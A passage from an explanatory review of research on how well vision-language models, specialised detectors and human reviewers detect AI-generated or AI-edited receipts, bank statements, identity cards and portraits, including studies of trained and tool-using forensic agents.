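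*TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from larger companies on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images in 28 languages. About 80% were screenshots and the rest were pictures of paper documents. The researchers removed the metadata and saved every image as a JPEG of the same quality, to make it harder to identify generated images by their file format.

| Images | Model | Recall | False positive rate |
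|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4o-Receipt | Claude Sonnet | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| TextRich, receipts | Qwen3.5-27B | 84.7% | 3.7% |
| TextRich, screenshots | Qwen3.5-27B | 61.4% | 0.5% |
| TextRich, tables | Qwen3.5-27B | 6.9% | 11.1% |
| TextFake | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.1% | 6.6% |
| TextFake | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.9% | 1.2% |
| TextFake | GPT-5.4 | 37.8% | 2.6% |

Qwen's result for receipts suggests that some signs of forgery survive. Wang and colleagues don't report whether those signs were wrong sums or something visual. All their real receipts came from one collection of scans, so the model may have relied partly on how those scans looked.

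Qwen did worse than guessing on tables, flagging a larger share of real ones than of generated ones. A table is usually only text in rows and columns, with no creased paper, background or shop name to judge. Bank statements are mostly tables, so the results for them might be closer to those for tables than to those for receipts, but neither study tested bank statements as a separate category.

The Claude result is particularly useful because both studies appear to have used the same model. Zhang, Ren and colleagues call theirs Claude Sonnet 4, but the model identifier they list is for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its recall was 97.2% in their receipt study and 50.9% in *TextFake*. The better generator in *TextFake* was probably one reason for the drop, but the images and instructions also differed. Only the receipt study told the model to check the arithmetic, and news pages and social media posts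 often contain no sums to check.

Zhang, Miao and colleagues found that Claude's overall accuracy was 95.2% on images from Qwen-Image-2, 84.1% on those from Nano-Banana-2 and 74.3% on those from GPT-Image-2. GPT-Image-2 was the hardest generator for all three models. It was also the best at reproducing the names and numbers in its instructions. Text-recognition software could read 70.0% of them in its images, compared with 41.8% for Qwen-Image-2. But legible text alone doesn't explain the difference in accuracy, because Seedream-5-Lite reproduced text nearly as well, at 62.8%, and Claude was still 92.4% accurate on its images.

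The researchers give the same accuracies for the whole benchmark as for GPT-Image-2 alone, so the recall figures in the table are probably for that generator only. Gemini's overall accuracy of 77.9% is also too high to match its separate results, which average 74.3%.

#### Text, paper and screens

Text seems to make detection harder. When GPT-Image-2 produced ordinary scenes without text, GPT-5.4 caught 93.3% of them and Claude caught 87.3%. The three models were also 12 or 13 percentage points more accurate on pictures of paper than on screenshots. A photographed receipt may therefore give a model more evidence to judge than a screenshot of a bank statement does.

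Zhang, Miao and colleagues argue that dense text hides the traces of generation. For specialised detectors, the explanation may simply be that they give lower scores to areas with dense text, as Fu and colleagues found. The cut-off at which B-Free wrongly flagged 5% of genuine documents was 0.78 in areas without text but only 0.21 in areas with dense text. A company can't adjust the cut-off in this way for a model that answers only "real" or "fake", except by changing the instructions.

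Specialised detectors also had trouble with documents made by GPT-Image-2. Eight of the nine existing detectors that Fu and colleagues tested performed close to chance.

#### Two studies of faces

Portraits contain no sums or addresses to check, so studies of AI-generated faces show how well vision-language models judge appearance alone. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, October 2026) tested six models on 50 real photographs and 350 portraits from seven generators. The table shows how often the models were right. Guessing would give 50%.

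| Generator | Average of six models | GPT-5.2, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Flux.2 Pro | 80.6% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 79.4% | 84.6% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 66.1% | 84.3% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 64.9% | 78.6% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 59.5% | 78.6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 54.5% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 50.4% | 65.8% |

Average detection accuracy fell from 79.4% on images from Gemini 2.5 to chance on images from Gemini 3. But images from Seedream 4.5 were slightly easier to detect than those from the older Seedream 4.0. Models weren't consistently better at detecting images from their own developer's generators.

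Salamon and colleagues also showed each model a real portrait beside a generated one and asked which was fake. Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 62.6% to 45.5%, although a document examiner would expect a genuine sample to help. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose slightly, from 78.8% to 82.5%, which could be chance. The two portraits showed different people, so a genuine statement from the same bank might still help a model judge another one.

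The researchers chose their models in December 2025, and newer ones are considerably better at detecting AI-generated faces. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 19 models on 198 portraits. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, had a balanced accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. However, the fakes came from two generators available in July 2025, a year before that model's release.

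Even good models made different mistakes. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 generated portraits but flagged 22.7% of the real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol caught about 87% and flagged only 1.5% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 68% of real photographs as fake, and LLaMA 4 Maverick accepted nearly everything.

Verdicts could also change for reasons unrelated to the portrait. Kim and colleagues tested each model six times, showing it four labelled examples before each test and changing the examples between tests. On average, a model changed its answer at least once for 25.7% of the portraits. Some of these changes were random variation that occurs even with identical instructions. An employer who submits the same receipt twice might get two different answers, and would have to measure how often that happens.

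### Recognising an image or checking it

A model can also explain its verdict, which might help an employee challenge a rejected claim. But Kim and colleagues found that the explanations tended to follow the verdict, whether or not it was right. Models often cited skin that looked too smooth. Answers citing this were right 24 percentage points more often than average on generated portraits, but 78 points less often on real photographs. A similar remark about a receipt's font might only restate the model's verdict that the receipt is fake.

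Salamon and colleagues were more positive. They found no invented faults in the explanations they checked, but those explanations covered only ten images, and one researcher did all the checking.

*Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give the right reason for their judgments. Its dataset has 1,507 edits of famous photographs, film stills and paintings, made with GPT Image 2, and 474 unedited originals. In 1,359 of the edits, the picture contradicted a known fact, such as by showing a jet airliner in a campaign print from 1900. The other 148 edits, such as replacing an unnamed bystander, contradicted no known fact. Two specialised detectors performed close to chance on the whole set, so there was little pixel evidence of editing to use.

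The researchers tested 36 models and counted an answer as well-founded only if it named the altered element or the fact the edit contradicted. Another AI model graded the answers, after the researchers compared its grades with their own on 206 examples. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave a well-founded answer for 55.1% of the edits when told to check the people, objects and era. The next best, GPT-5.6, did so for 36.0%. Gemini's figure would be about 61% without the 148 edits that contradicted nothing. Gemini called 80.5% of the edited pictures fake, so many of its correct verdicts came without the right reason. It stated the contradicted fact in only 37.2% of cases.

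#### Remembering people who aren't there

Bao and colleagues replaced a famous person's face with an invented one in 132 of the photographs. When asked only whether these pictures were authentic, Gemini 3.8 Flash still named the original person in 74.2% of its answers. In one edited photograph of John F. Kennedy, a model rejected the new face when shown the face alone, but identified Kennedy and called the picture authentic when shown the whole photograph.

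This happened in other cases too. The model Kimi-K3 could tell the replacement face from the original in 55 of 119 tests, but in 35 of those 55 it still called the full photograph authentic. It probably recognised the scene, and apparently relied on the photograph's familiarity instead of comparing the details.

Results from cropped pictures support this explanation. For 145 edits away from the main figure, the researchers cropped each picture to the altered area and some of its surroundings, which removed the familiar composition, and added a caption with the event and date. All 21 models that usually recognised the full pictures and caught at least a tenth of the edits then gave well-founded answers more often. Adding the same caption to the full picture didn't help. The improvement was small for some models, such as Kimi-K3, whose rate rose only from 3.4% to 8.3%.

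#### How far famous photographs resemble documents

A model is unlikely to remember one employee's lunch receipt, so it can't mistake a changed total for one it remembers. However, its training data may include many examples of a large bank's statement or a state's driver's licence. If so, the model might recognise the design and accept the document without checking the details, or report what such documents normally contain instead of what this one contains. This plausibly extends the *Mandela-Bench* results, but the study included no routine documents.

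The models also benefited from facts they had learned, which wouldn't help with most receipts. They caught the airliner because they knew when jets were invented, but they have no such knowledge of what someone paid for lunch on a particular Tuesday. Most forged receipts are closer to the 148 edits that contradicted no fact, and no model flagged those more than 7 percentage points more often than it wrongly flagged originals. A changed amount on a receipt may conflict with the other figures, but a changed date often conflicts with nothing in the image.

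## Can anyone detect a single altered field?

Changing one field leaves the rest of a document genuine, so a verifier has to notice that a few digits look wrong or conflict with other information. Researchers have tested people, specialised detectors and vision-language models on such edits, which were made at first with ordinary software and later with AI.

### Receipts altered by hand

For *Receipt Dataset for Document Forgery Detection* (2023), Martínez Tornés, Taburet and colleagues asked 19 volunteers to alter scanned receipts. Most volunteers had a computer science background, but the researchers wanted a range of skills and let them use any software. The volunteers mostly chose Paint or GIMP, a free image editor. They changed 455 areas on 163 receipts, usually by copying characters from elsewhere on the same receipt. About half of the changes affected the total or the payment.

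The collection, called FindIt Again, also has 825 unforged receipts. About half of all its receipts have innocent handwritten notes, stamps or highlighting, so a verifier can't treat every added mark as fraud. The researchers set aside 218 receipts for testing, including 35 forgeries.

In January 2023, ChatGPT was given the text of each test receipt, without the picture, and asked whether the receipt was fraudulent. It called seven receipts suspicious, four of them correctly. Two of those four had figures that didn't add up, and one had two different dates. ChatGPT flagged the fourth because it was dated 2014 and ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021. That reason makes no sense, but a volunteer had in fact changed the year from 2018. One of the three false alarms involved a genuine shop called Triple Six Point Enterprise 666.

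Martínez Tornés and colleagues report a recall of 88.57% for this test, but ChatGPT caught 4 of the 35 forgeries, which is a recall of 11.4%. The published figure is evidently the share of forgeries that ChatGPT accepted.

#### Vision-language models on the same receipts

In *Can Multi-modal (reasoning) LLMs detect document manipulation?*, Liang, Zewde and colleagues (2025) gave newer models the images of the test receipts. They told each model to check the layout, fonts, sums, dates and merchant details, then score the receipt from 0 (legitimate) to 1 (fraudulent).

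| Verifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without reasoning | 0.51 |
| Neural network trained on JPEG traces | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.47 |

With only 35 forgeries, each AUC could be off by about 0.1 in either direction, so o1 probably did better than guessing, but most of the other models may not have.

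Its accuracy was 83.85% on the 192 receipts for which Liang and colleagues counted its answers. Accepting every receipt would have done as well, because 183 of the full set of 218 were genuine. It wrongly flagged two genuine receipts and missed 29 forgeries, so it caught at most six, a recall of no more than 17%. A lower cut-off would have caught more forgeries but given the employer many more false alarms, because most of the missed forgeries scored below 0.05, as did many genuine receipts.

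Liang and colleagues report that o1 detected wrong line totals, tax and change, conflicting dates, and merchant details that differed between the top and bottom of a receipt. It also detected some mismatched fonts, but tended to miss forgeries whose figures still added up. Its false alarms came from contradictions with harmless explanations, such as a shop that printed both its head office and branch addresses, or a small rounding difference.

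A detector that works on small areas can fail on whole documents because each document gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. Martínez Tornés and colleagues trained the neural network on squares of 128 by 128 pixels, and about 79% of the squares it flagged contained an edit. But when Liang and colleagues treated a receipt as forged if the network flagged any of its squares, it did no better than guessing. If such a network wrongly flagged one genuine square in five, and its errors were independent, a genuine receipt of 20 squares would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm.

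### The Idiap study of identity cards

Vidit, Korshunov and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland had more encouraging results in *Detecting Text Manipulation in Images using Vision Language Models* (2025). They used pictures of plastic identity cards with invented designs. A generative model had altered text in 786 of these, and another 786 were unaltered. The researchers published F1 scores for each group. Because the groups were the same size, readers can calculate the recall and false positive rate from those scores to within a few percentage points.

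| Verifier | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, high resolution | 92% | 22% |
| TruFor, high resolution | 75% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, low resolution | 34% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 18% | 12% |
| TruFor, low resolution | 12% | 12% |

At high resolution, GPT-4o caught about nine in ten altered cards but also flagged more than a fifth of the unaltered ones. A bank that relied on it would reject too many honest customers to keep using it.

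Resolution made a large difference. In the low-resolution setting, which shrank each picture until its longer side was 512 pixels, GPT-4o missed about two-thirds of the altered cards. A company that chose this setting to save money could lose most of the model's ability to detect edits, and might mistake the drop in flags for a drop in forgeries.

GPT-4o's answers also depended on its instructions. In the full version, Vidit and colleagues told it that the cards were invented and that it should ignore printing flaws. When they left this out, GPT-4o labeled every card as manipulated.

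The researchers published two examples of GPT-4o's reasoning. In one, it correctly identified an altered name and date of birth on a card because their font, sharpness and texture differed from the surrounding text. It also flagged that the card expired in 1977, before the holder's stated birth year of 1991. In the other, it found a distorted word in the title on a book cover but missed another altered word.

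However, these edits were fairly crude. Vidit and colleagues note that most of the altered text blended badly with the background, leaving jagged edges. By contrast, characters that volunteers copied from one part of a receipt to another already matched the rest of it. That may be why GPT-4o did well on these cards but no better than guessing on the FindIt Again receipts, even though an AI model had altered the cards and people using Paint had altered many of the receipts.

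### AIForge-Doc

*AIForge-Doc* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, February 2026) tested edits by much better generative models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Ideogram v2 Edit changed one number or code in each of 4,061 receipts and forms. An edit took less than a second and cost about one cent. The changed area covered a median of 0.92% of the image, and the rest stayed exactly the same. The researchers compared every edited image with its original and rejected any that looked garbled or incoherent.

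The study's corresponding author works at Scam AI, the company behind GPT4o-Receipt. People from the company also worked on the FindIt Again test and on both studies described below. The Idiap study is the only one of the five without a Scam AI author.

Wu and colleagues tested three verifiers on 812 of the forgeries and 812 genuine documents. TruFor, which looks for breaks in the traces left by cameras and image processing, had an AUC of 0.751. The DocTamper detector, which also uses JPEG traces, had an AUC of 0.563. GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.509, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Even at its best cut-off, TruFor classified only 73.1% of the documents correctly.

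TruFor's AUC was 0.778 for Gemini's edits and 0.521 for Ideogram's. The Ideogram figure is uncertain because it comes from only 85 forgeries, but it suggests that a forger's choice of tool can greatly affect detection. Wu and colleagues enlarged small areas before Gemini edited them and shrank them afterwards, so TruFor may have partly detected this resizing instead of traces left by Gemini.

#### Finding the pixels but missing the forgery

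TruFor was better at ranking pixels than documents, with a pixel AUC of 0.916. But it also marks areas of genuine documents as unusual, and its overall score often failed to separate genuine documents from forgeries.

A detector can also miss an alteration because it examines the wrong part of the image. Fu and colleagues scored 25 areas of each AI-generated image and compared the most suspicious area with the central square that many detectors rely on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.327 for documents and 0.241 for other pictures. A model had regenerated these images in full, so every area could contain some evidence, whereas the centre would contain none if a forger had changed only a date near the top of a page.

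#### Why GPT-4o failed

Wu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o couldn't rely on contradictions because the new values looked plausible on their own. That is true of many of these forgeries. About a third of them changed a phone number or the digits in an address, and others changed details such as the number of days a shop allows for returns. A receipt rarely contains anything that would contradict a new phone number.

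But about a quarter of the documents were Indonesian receipts, and the edit usually changed a price or total. The researchers chose each new amount at random and left the other figures alone, so many of these receipts should no longer have added up. In one of the forms, "2019/2020" became "2319/2920", which most people would notice. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether any number had been altered, but didn't tell it to check the sums. With that instruction, a model might have caught more of the changed amounts, though probably not the changed phone numbers.

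Wu and colleagues used the same November 2024 version of GPT-4o as Vidit and colleagues, so an update can't explain why the model did so much better on the identity cards. The instructions and documents differed, but the quality of the edits is probably the main reason.

### When the forger's own model is the judge

Wu and colleagues also tried GPT-Image-1, but none of its edits were good enough to use. Its successor, GPT-Image-2, could make usable edits by April 2026. That month, some of the same researchers published *When the Forger Is the Judge*, a test of 3,066 documents that GPT-Image-2 had edited. The targeted fields included totals, dates and transaction numbers, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*.

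The table compares AUCs from the two studies.

| Verifier | Gemini and Ideogram edits | GPT-Image-2 edits |
|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.751 | 0.599 |
| DocTamper detector | 0.563 | 0.585 |
| Vision-language model | 0.509 (GPT-4o) | 0.532 (the model that made the edits) |

TruFor had been the only one of the three that was clearly useful, and it lost most of its advantage.

GPT-Image-2 classified nearly 85% of its own forgeries as genuine. More detailed instructions made its judgements worse because it began to produce false reasons for them. Vidit and colleagues had found that more detailed instructions helped GPT-4o on the identity cards, so a company has to test instructions on its own documents to know whether more detail will help.

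As a control, the researchers also ran TruFor and the DocTamper detector on traditional cut-and-paste edits, and both were still accurate. *AIForge-Doc* had left unclear whether TruFor did badly there because it isn't designed for documents or because AI edits leave fewer traces. Its success on traditional edits suggests that the AI edits are the main problem. This doesn't mean the detectors are reliable against every traditional edit, though. In *DOCFORGE-BENCH*, both did badly at locating the changes on 35 receipts that appear to be the FindIt Again forgeries.

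#### People comparing pairs

The researchers also showed people an edited document next to the original and asked which was the forgery. The participants were right 50.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

These people had the original, which a verifier almost never has, but it helps mainly with finding the changed field. If two receipts differ only in that one says $48 and the other $98, anyone can see which number changed. To work out which amount is the original, they need to notice a flaw in the new digits or add up the items. The result therefore suggests that people could see no useful flaws, and that they either didn't check the figures or mostly had none to check. It doesn't show how well an auditor would do with a calculator and the employee's earlier claims.

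### What loan reviewers noticed

All of these tests used separate images. A lender usually receives several documents about the same person, often as PDFs, and can compare them. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experienced reviewers would notice forgeries in that situation.

The researchers started with 47 genuine PDFs belonging to one of them, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms. AI agents used a PDF editing tool to replace his name, address and identifying numbers with those of three invented loan applicants. The agents edited the native files, so the banks' and employers' fonts and layouts stayed the same. They changed several identity fields in a file but no amounts, dates or balances. This produced 134 forged PDFs, in packages of 47, 42 and 45.

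The agents also made mistakes. An account number might differ between the summary and the details of the same statement, or one applicant might have different taxpayer numbers on two forms. Ren and colleagues knew about these mismatches and left them in.

They used Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to hire three people with experience in underwriting or loan processing, and gave each of them one package. The reviewers knew they were taking part in research, but not that every file was a forgery. Their task was to do an ordinary loan review and report any problems, including doubts about authenticity. They marked each file "clear", "suspicious" or "insufficient information" and gave a reason for each answer.

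Of the reviewers' 132 judgements, 115 were "clear". Ren and colleagues compared the reasons for the other 17 with the original documents. In 14 cases (10.6% of all judgements), the reviewer had found a real trace of the edit. Two of these were requests for more information, so the reviewers explicitly called a file suspicious for a valid reason in only 12 cases (9.1%).

| Mismatched identifiers | Judgements | Reviewer found a trace of the edit |
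|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39.1%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6.4%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

All 14 traces were mismatched identifiers. Reviewers were much more likely to notice a mismatch within one file than between two, perhaps because comparing 40 or more files is tedious. No reviewer reported that the account numbers on bank statements differed from those on payslips.

When reviewers commented on appearance, they were always wrong. In seven cases a reviewer thought the transactions on a savings statement looked cropped or edited, or that the background was inconsistent, but the genuine statements have the same shaded bands. The researchers counted these seven judgements as successes only because the reviewer had also noticed an account number that didn't match. Reviewers suspected three other files for reasons unrelated to the forgery, such as a large transfer that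 had really happened.

Nobody mentioned that some payslips still had the original owner's name in their PDF bookmarks. The reviewers' software may not have displayed the bookmarks, but a program that read the whole file could have found the name.

#### Limits of the study

Only three reviewers took part, and each saw a different package, so the 10.6% is weak evidence about underwriters in general. The same identifiers and reviewers' comments also recur across many files, so the 132 judgements are far from independent.

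The test included no genuine files, so the reviewers' false positive rate is unknown. Someone who called every file suspicious because its account numbers didn't match would have done well, but might reject many honest applicants who have several accounts.

The reviewers may not have worked as carefully as they would for a lender. They earned $25 or $30 for a task the researchers advertised as taking one to three hours, which allows between one and four minutes a file. Some of their notes repeated the same wording about payroll for unrelated types of document. One reviewer also reported mislabelling files and changed 18 answers from "suspicious" to "clear".

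Reviewers succeeded on none of the 31 files without a mismatch. That fits with reviewers depending on contradictions but doesn't prove they did. Most of those files were credit-card statements, which reviewers may read less carefully regardless of their content. Ren and colleagues work for Scam AI, which has an interest in showing that people miss forgeries. Only one of them judged whether each reviewer's reason matched a real edit.

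They also avoid claiming that 90% of such forgeries would get past a lender. A lender might catch a forgery that looked perfect by confirming the applicant's income with the employer, for example.

### Contradictions and appearance

ChatGPT, o1 and the loan reviewers mostly succeeded when an edit contradicted other information. They were far less successful at detecting edits from a field's appearance. The main exception is the Idiap study, whose edits had visible flaws. TruFor also detected many of Gemini's edits without understanding the text, but it lost most of that ability on edits made with GPT-Image-2.

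An altered field can create a contradiction only if the same information appears elsewhere or the verifier can calculate it from something else. Fields differ greatly in this respect.

| Changed field | Possible contradiction in the same document | Possible contradiction in other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Total on a receipt | Items, tax, or cash and change | Card statement |
| Deposit on a bank statement | Every later balance | Payslip |
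| Account number | The same number elsewhere in the statement | Balance letter or payslip |
| Date on a receipt | Often none | Card statement or travel booking |
| Shop's phone number | Often none | Another receipt from the same shop |

Suppose an employee changes the date on a restaurant receipt from Saturday to Monday so that a weekend meal looks like a business lunch. The receipt may still be internally consistent, and the employer could catch the change only with outside information, such as a card record or a calendar.

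This also means an overall detection rate can be misleading. A model that is good at arithmetic should do better on a test with many changed totals than on one with many changed phone numbers, which it has almost nothing to check against. Most published results don't separate edits that create a contradiction from edits that don't.

A careful forger can also avoid many of these contradictions. Ren and colleagues point out that replacing each identifier consistently throughout a package would have removed every clue their reviewers found. They didn't test such a package, so they can't say whether the reviewers would have found other clues.

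A verifier who asks for more documents gives a forger more chances to make a mistake. The extra documents help only if someone compares them, and the loan reviewers reported few of the mismatches between files. Software could compare every account number and name in a package within seconds, but it would need to allow for honest people who move house, have several accounts or receive documents that hide different digits of the same number. Ren and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms such a check would cause.

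### Newer models

There seem to be no published tests of GPT-6, Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2 on single-field edits. The GPT-4o version in the Idiap and *AIForge-Doc* studies dates from November 2024, and the FindIt Again models are from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

Newer models are probably much better at reading a crumpled receipt, checking its sums and comparing forty files without becoming less accurate. They could well have found most of the mismatches the loan reviewers missed. It is less clear that they would notice a well-made edit that contradicts nothing. Even the 2026 models in *Mandela-Bench* could hardly tell such edits from the originals.

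## Do training and forensic tools make the models reliable?

Most of the vision-language models tested so far were general models with no training in detecting forgeries, so their poor results may understate what such models can do. Researchers have tried training models on labelled forgeries, combining them with specialised detectors, and letting them choose among forensic tools. Each approach has raised scores, sometimes by a lot. The gains are less dependable on unfamiliar types of document and on forgeries from unfamiliar generators, both of which a company is likely to receive.

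### Training on forgeries

In *TextShield-R1*, Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to find altered text and explain what is wrong with it. They began with easier material than documents, using 240,000 altered or generated pictures of ordinary subjects and 120,000 real ones. The model had to label each picture as real, wholly generated or partly altered. For altered pictures, it also had to describe the changed object and mark its position.

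Training on ordinary pictures can damage a model's ability to read. A version that learned only to label such pictures later read 12.7% of altered text correctly, compared with 21.9% for a version that skipped this stage. Mixing reading exercises into this stage, such as giving the model a position on a page and asking what was written there, raised the share to 40.9%.

The model then trained on documents, signs and cards. About a quarter of these images came with written explanations, which the model learned to imitate. For the rest, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers about the same image, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If someone has changed the total on a receipt to $98.00, for example, an answer earns points for calling the receipt altered, identifying the type of edit, putting a box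 around the total, reading it as "98.00", and following the required format. The score doesn't depend on whether the stated reasons are true.

The table shows how often each model correctly labelled an image as real, wholly generated or altered. About half the images in the full collection are real, so a model that labelled every image real would be right about half the time.

| Test images | GPT-4o, untrained | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary training | TextShield-R1 |
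|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training images | 51.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| New sources and styles | 53.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| New forgery methods | 37.8% | 73.6% | 88.8% |
| New languages | 48.3% | 85.1% | 85.5% |

Training clearly helps. Even a model with ordinary training on the same images did much better than GPT-4o. The more elaborate curriculum added 15 percentage points on new forgery methods but less than 2 on images from new sources. The new-source test is the closest match for a lender whose statements look unlike the training images, and TextShield-R1 was wrong more than a quarter of the time on that test.

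The 88.8% result for new methods is weak evidence about how the model would do on the next commercial generator. The three methods kept out of training, SR-Net, ControlNet and TextDiffuser-2, date from 2019 to 2024, while the training images already included some from GPT-4o's much newer image generator. Qu and colleagues also report only overall accuracy, so a company can't tell how many genuine documents the model would flag.

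Most of the improvement came from the early training on ordinary pictures. Without it, accuracy on familiar images fell from 88.1% to 75.8%. Reinforcement learning added less than one point, but it meant the researchers needed to write explanations for only a quarter of the images. That could matter to a bank that can't send customers' documents to an outside company to have explanations written.

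### Combining a detector with a language model

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Sharp Eyes to Expert Mind*, found that the obvious way to combine a specialised detector with a vision-language model, running both and merging their answers, did slightly worse than the detector alone.

The researchers had more success when they used the detector to train the language model. First, they trained the model to focus on small areas, partly by enlarging the altered areas it had missed. Then they trained it to make the numbers its first layer computed for each patch of an image resemble the detector's. Using later layers worked less well, probably because they represent meaning more than texture. The researchers removed the detector after training, so the finished model ran at almost its original speed.

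The table shows how well each system located altered text. The score is the area where the predicted and correct boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

| System | Average of seven test sets | DocTamper test images | Hand-made forgeries, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, ordinary training | 0.244 | 0.696 | 0.018 and 0.019 |
| Detector alone | 0.450 | 0.839 | 0.034 and 0.049 |
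| Both, with merged answers | 0.428 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Language model taught by the detector | 0.505 | 0.890 | 0.131 and 0.101 |

The model was trained on images with forgeries made by software, and it was very good at locating similar ones. On forgeries that people had made for two competitions, it did several times better than the detector but still located very little of the altered text. Lin and colleagues also trained it on a second dataset with a wider range of edits, but its scores on the hand-made forgeries hardly changed (0.128 and 0.108).

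Every image was resized to 512 by 512 pixels, which probably hurt all the systems. A digit on a full-page statement would be only a few pixels tall at that size. Higher resolution might improve the scores, but it wasn't tested.

#### The GenText-Forensics challenge

GenText-Forensics was a 2026 competition in which systems had to detect forged documents in many languages, locate the changes and write a report explaining them. *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (Koltsov, Vatolin and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came third.

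Their system begins with the DocTamper detector, which they retrained on documents from the challenge. It draws a numbered red box around each suspicious area. A vision-language model then examines the boxes and discards likely false alarms, such as logos and stamps. A second vision-language model receives the remaining boxes and the document's full text. It looks for contradictions that leave no trace in the pixels, such as totals that don't add up or a bank account number in the wrong format for its country. It then writes the report.

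In tests on 500 images, the system's overall score was much higher when the boxes were drawn on the image (0.794) than when the language model received only their coordinates (0.659). A company that connects a detector to a general model could also draw the boxes on the image without any training.

On a set of 100 documents, the full system scored 0.810 overall. It scored 0.98 for detection (F1 for whole documents), 0.62 for location (the average of pixel F1 and overlap) and 0.88 for explanation.

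The 0.98 mostly reflects the retrained detector. A simpler version scored 1.00 with an untrained language model that had to keep every area the detector marked. The trained language models helped more with location and report quality. The training and test documents both came from the challenge, so these scores don't show how well the system would work on another company's documents.

The explanation score is even harder to interpret because it measures how similar a report's wording is to a reference report. One untrained version scored 0.86, although Koltsov and colleagues say it produced "no usable explanation". The 0.88 is therefore poor evidence that the explanations were right. An AI judge gave the full system's reports an average of 70.5 out of 100 for factual accuracy, reasoning and completeness, but the judge was the same base model that the researchers had trained to write the reports.

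### Agents that choose their tools

Different detectors often fail on different image generators. On a set of real photographs and pictures from GPT-Image-1, the detector Veritas was right 76% of the time and the detector SDAIE only 36%. On pictures from Z-Image Turbo, SDAIE was right every time and Veritas only 35% of the time. An agent that chose the right detector for each picture could do better than either detector alone.

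*FACT* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2027), a paper released in September 2026, presents such an agent. It has 13 tools: five existing detectors and eight simpler measurements of features such as noise, texture and JPEG compression. For each image, the agent chooses a tool, reads the result, and either calls another tool or gives its verdict.

To train it, the researchers first had GPT-5.1 write instructions for using the tools, test them on labelled images and revise them after seeing its mistakes. The researchers kept a revision only if it improved accuracy on a separate batch of images. They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to imitate GPT-5.1's use of the tools. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and penalise wrong verdicts and unnecessary tool calls.

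The table shows accuracy on two test sets, each half real and half generated. The agent was not trained on output from any of the nine generators in the second set.

| System | 21 generators and other sources | Nine new generators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, judging the image directly | 87.9% | 50.8% |
| Best single detector on each set | 78.6% | 76.9% |
| Majority vote of the five detectors | 73.0% | 75.3% |
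| GPT-5.1 with the tools and instructions | 89.4% | 75.1% |
| FACT | 91.4% | 82.4% |

This is good evidence that tools can make up for some of a general model's weaknesses. GPT-5.1 did no better than guessing on images from the new generators, which included GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro, but with tools it was right about three-quarters of the time. The smaller trained agent beat both GPT-5.1 with tools and a simple vote among the detectors, though it was still wrong on more than one in six images.

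Chen and colleagues report results for general images and faces but not for documents. The real pictures in both sets above came from the same four photograph collections, all published by 2016. Some of the tools measure compression and noise, so the agent may have partly learned to recognize those older collections.

An agent for checking receipts would need different tools, such as a text reader, a calculator and a program that inspects PDF files. These could make it much better at finding contradictions. But choosing among tools can't help with an altered date if none of them can detect the change.

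### When an explanation misleads

A reviewer who rejects a claim will want a reason. In TextShield-R1, one model both decides whether an image is forged and writes the explanation. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) separated these jobs in FOX, a system described in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*. They trained a detector that uses no language and froze it. They then trained a small vision-language model to write explanations from the picture, the word "real" or "fake", and some information derived from the detector's internal features.

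FOX freezes its detector, so learning to write explanations can't make its verdicts worse. A version trained on both tasks together averaged 93.4% AUC on unfamiliar generators, compared with 97.4% for FOX.

However, FOX's language model generates a justification for whatever verdict the detector gives, even a wrong one. In one example, the detector classified a manipulated picture of a birthday cake as real, and the explanation cited the natural-looking frosting but missed the flat lettering added to the image. In others, the detector flagged real photographs of a cyclist and a chef as fake, and the explanations described ordinary blur and grain as signs of artificial skin. Giakoumoglou and colleagues warn that the explanations are not a full account of how the detector reached its decision.

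The GenText-Forensics entry has a related weakness, because its language models learned from explanations by a larger model that already had the correct answers. The researchers removed explanations that revealed this, for example by mentioning "the mask", but the rest could still teach a model to write confidently about evidence it couldn't have found by itself.

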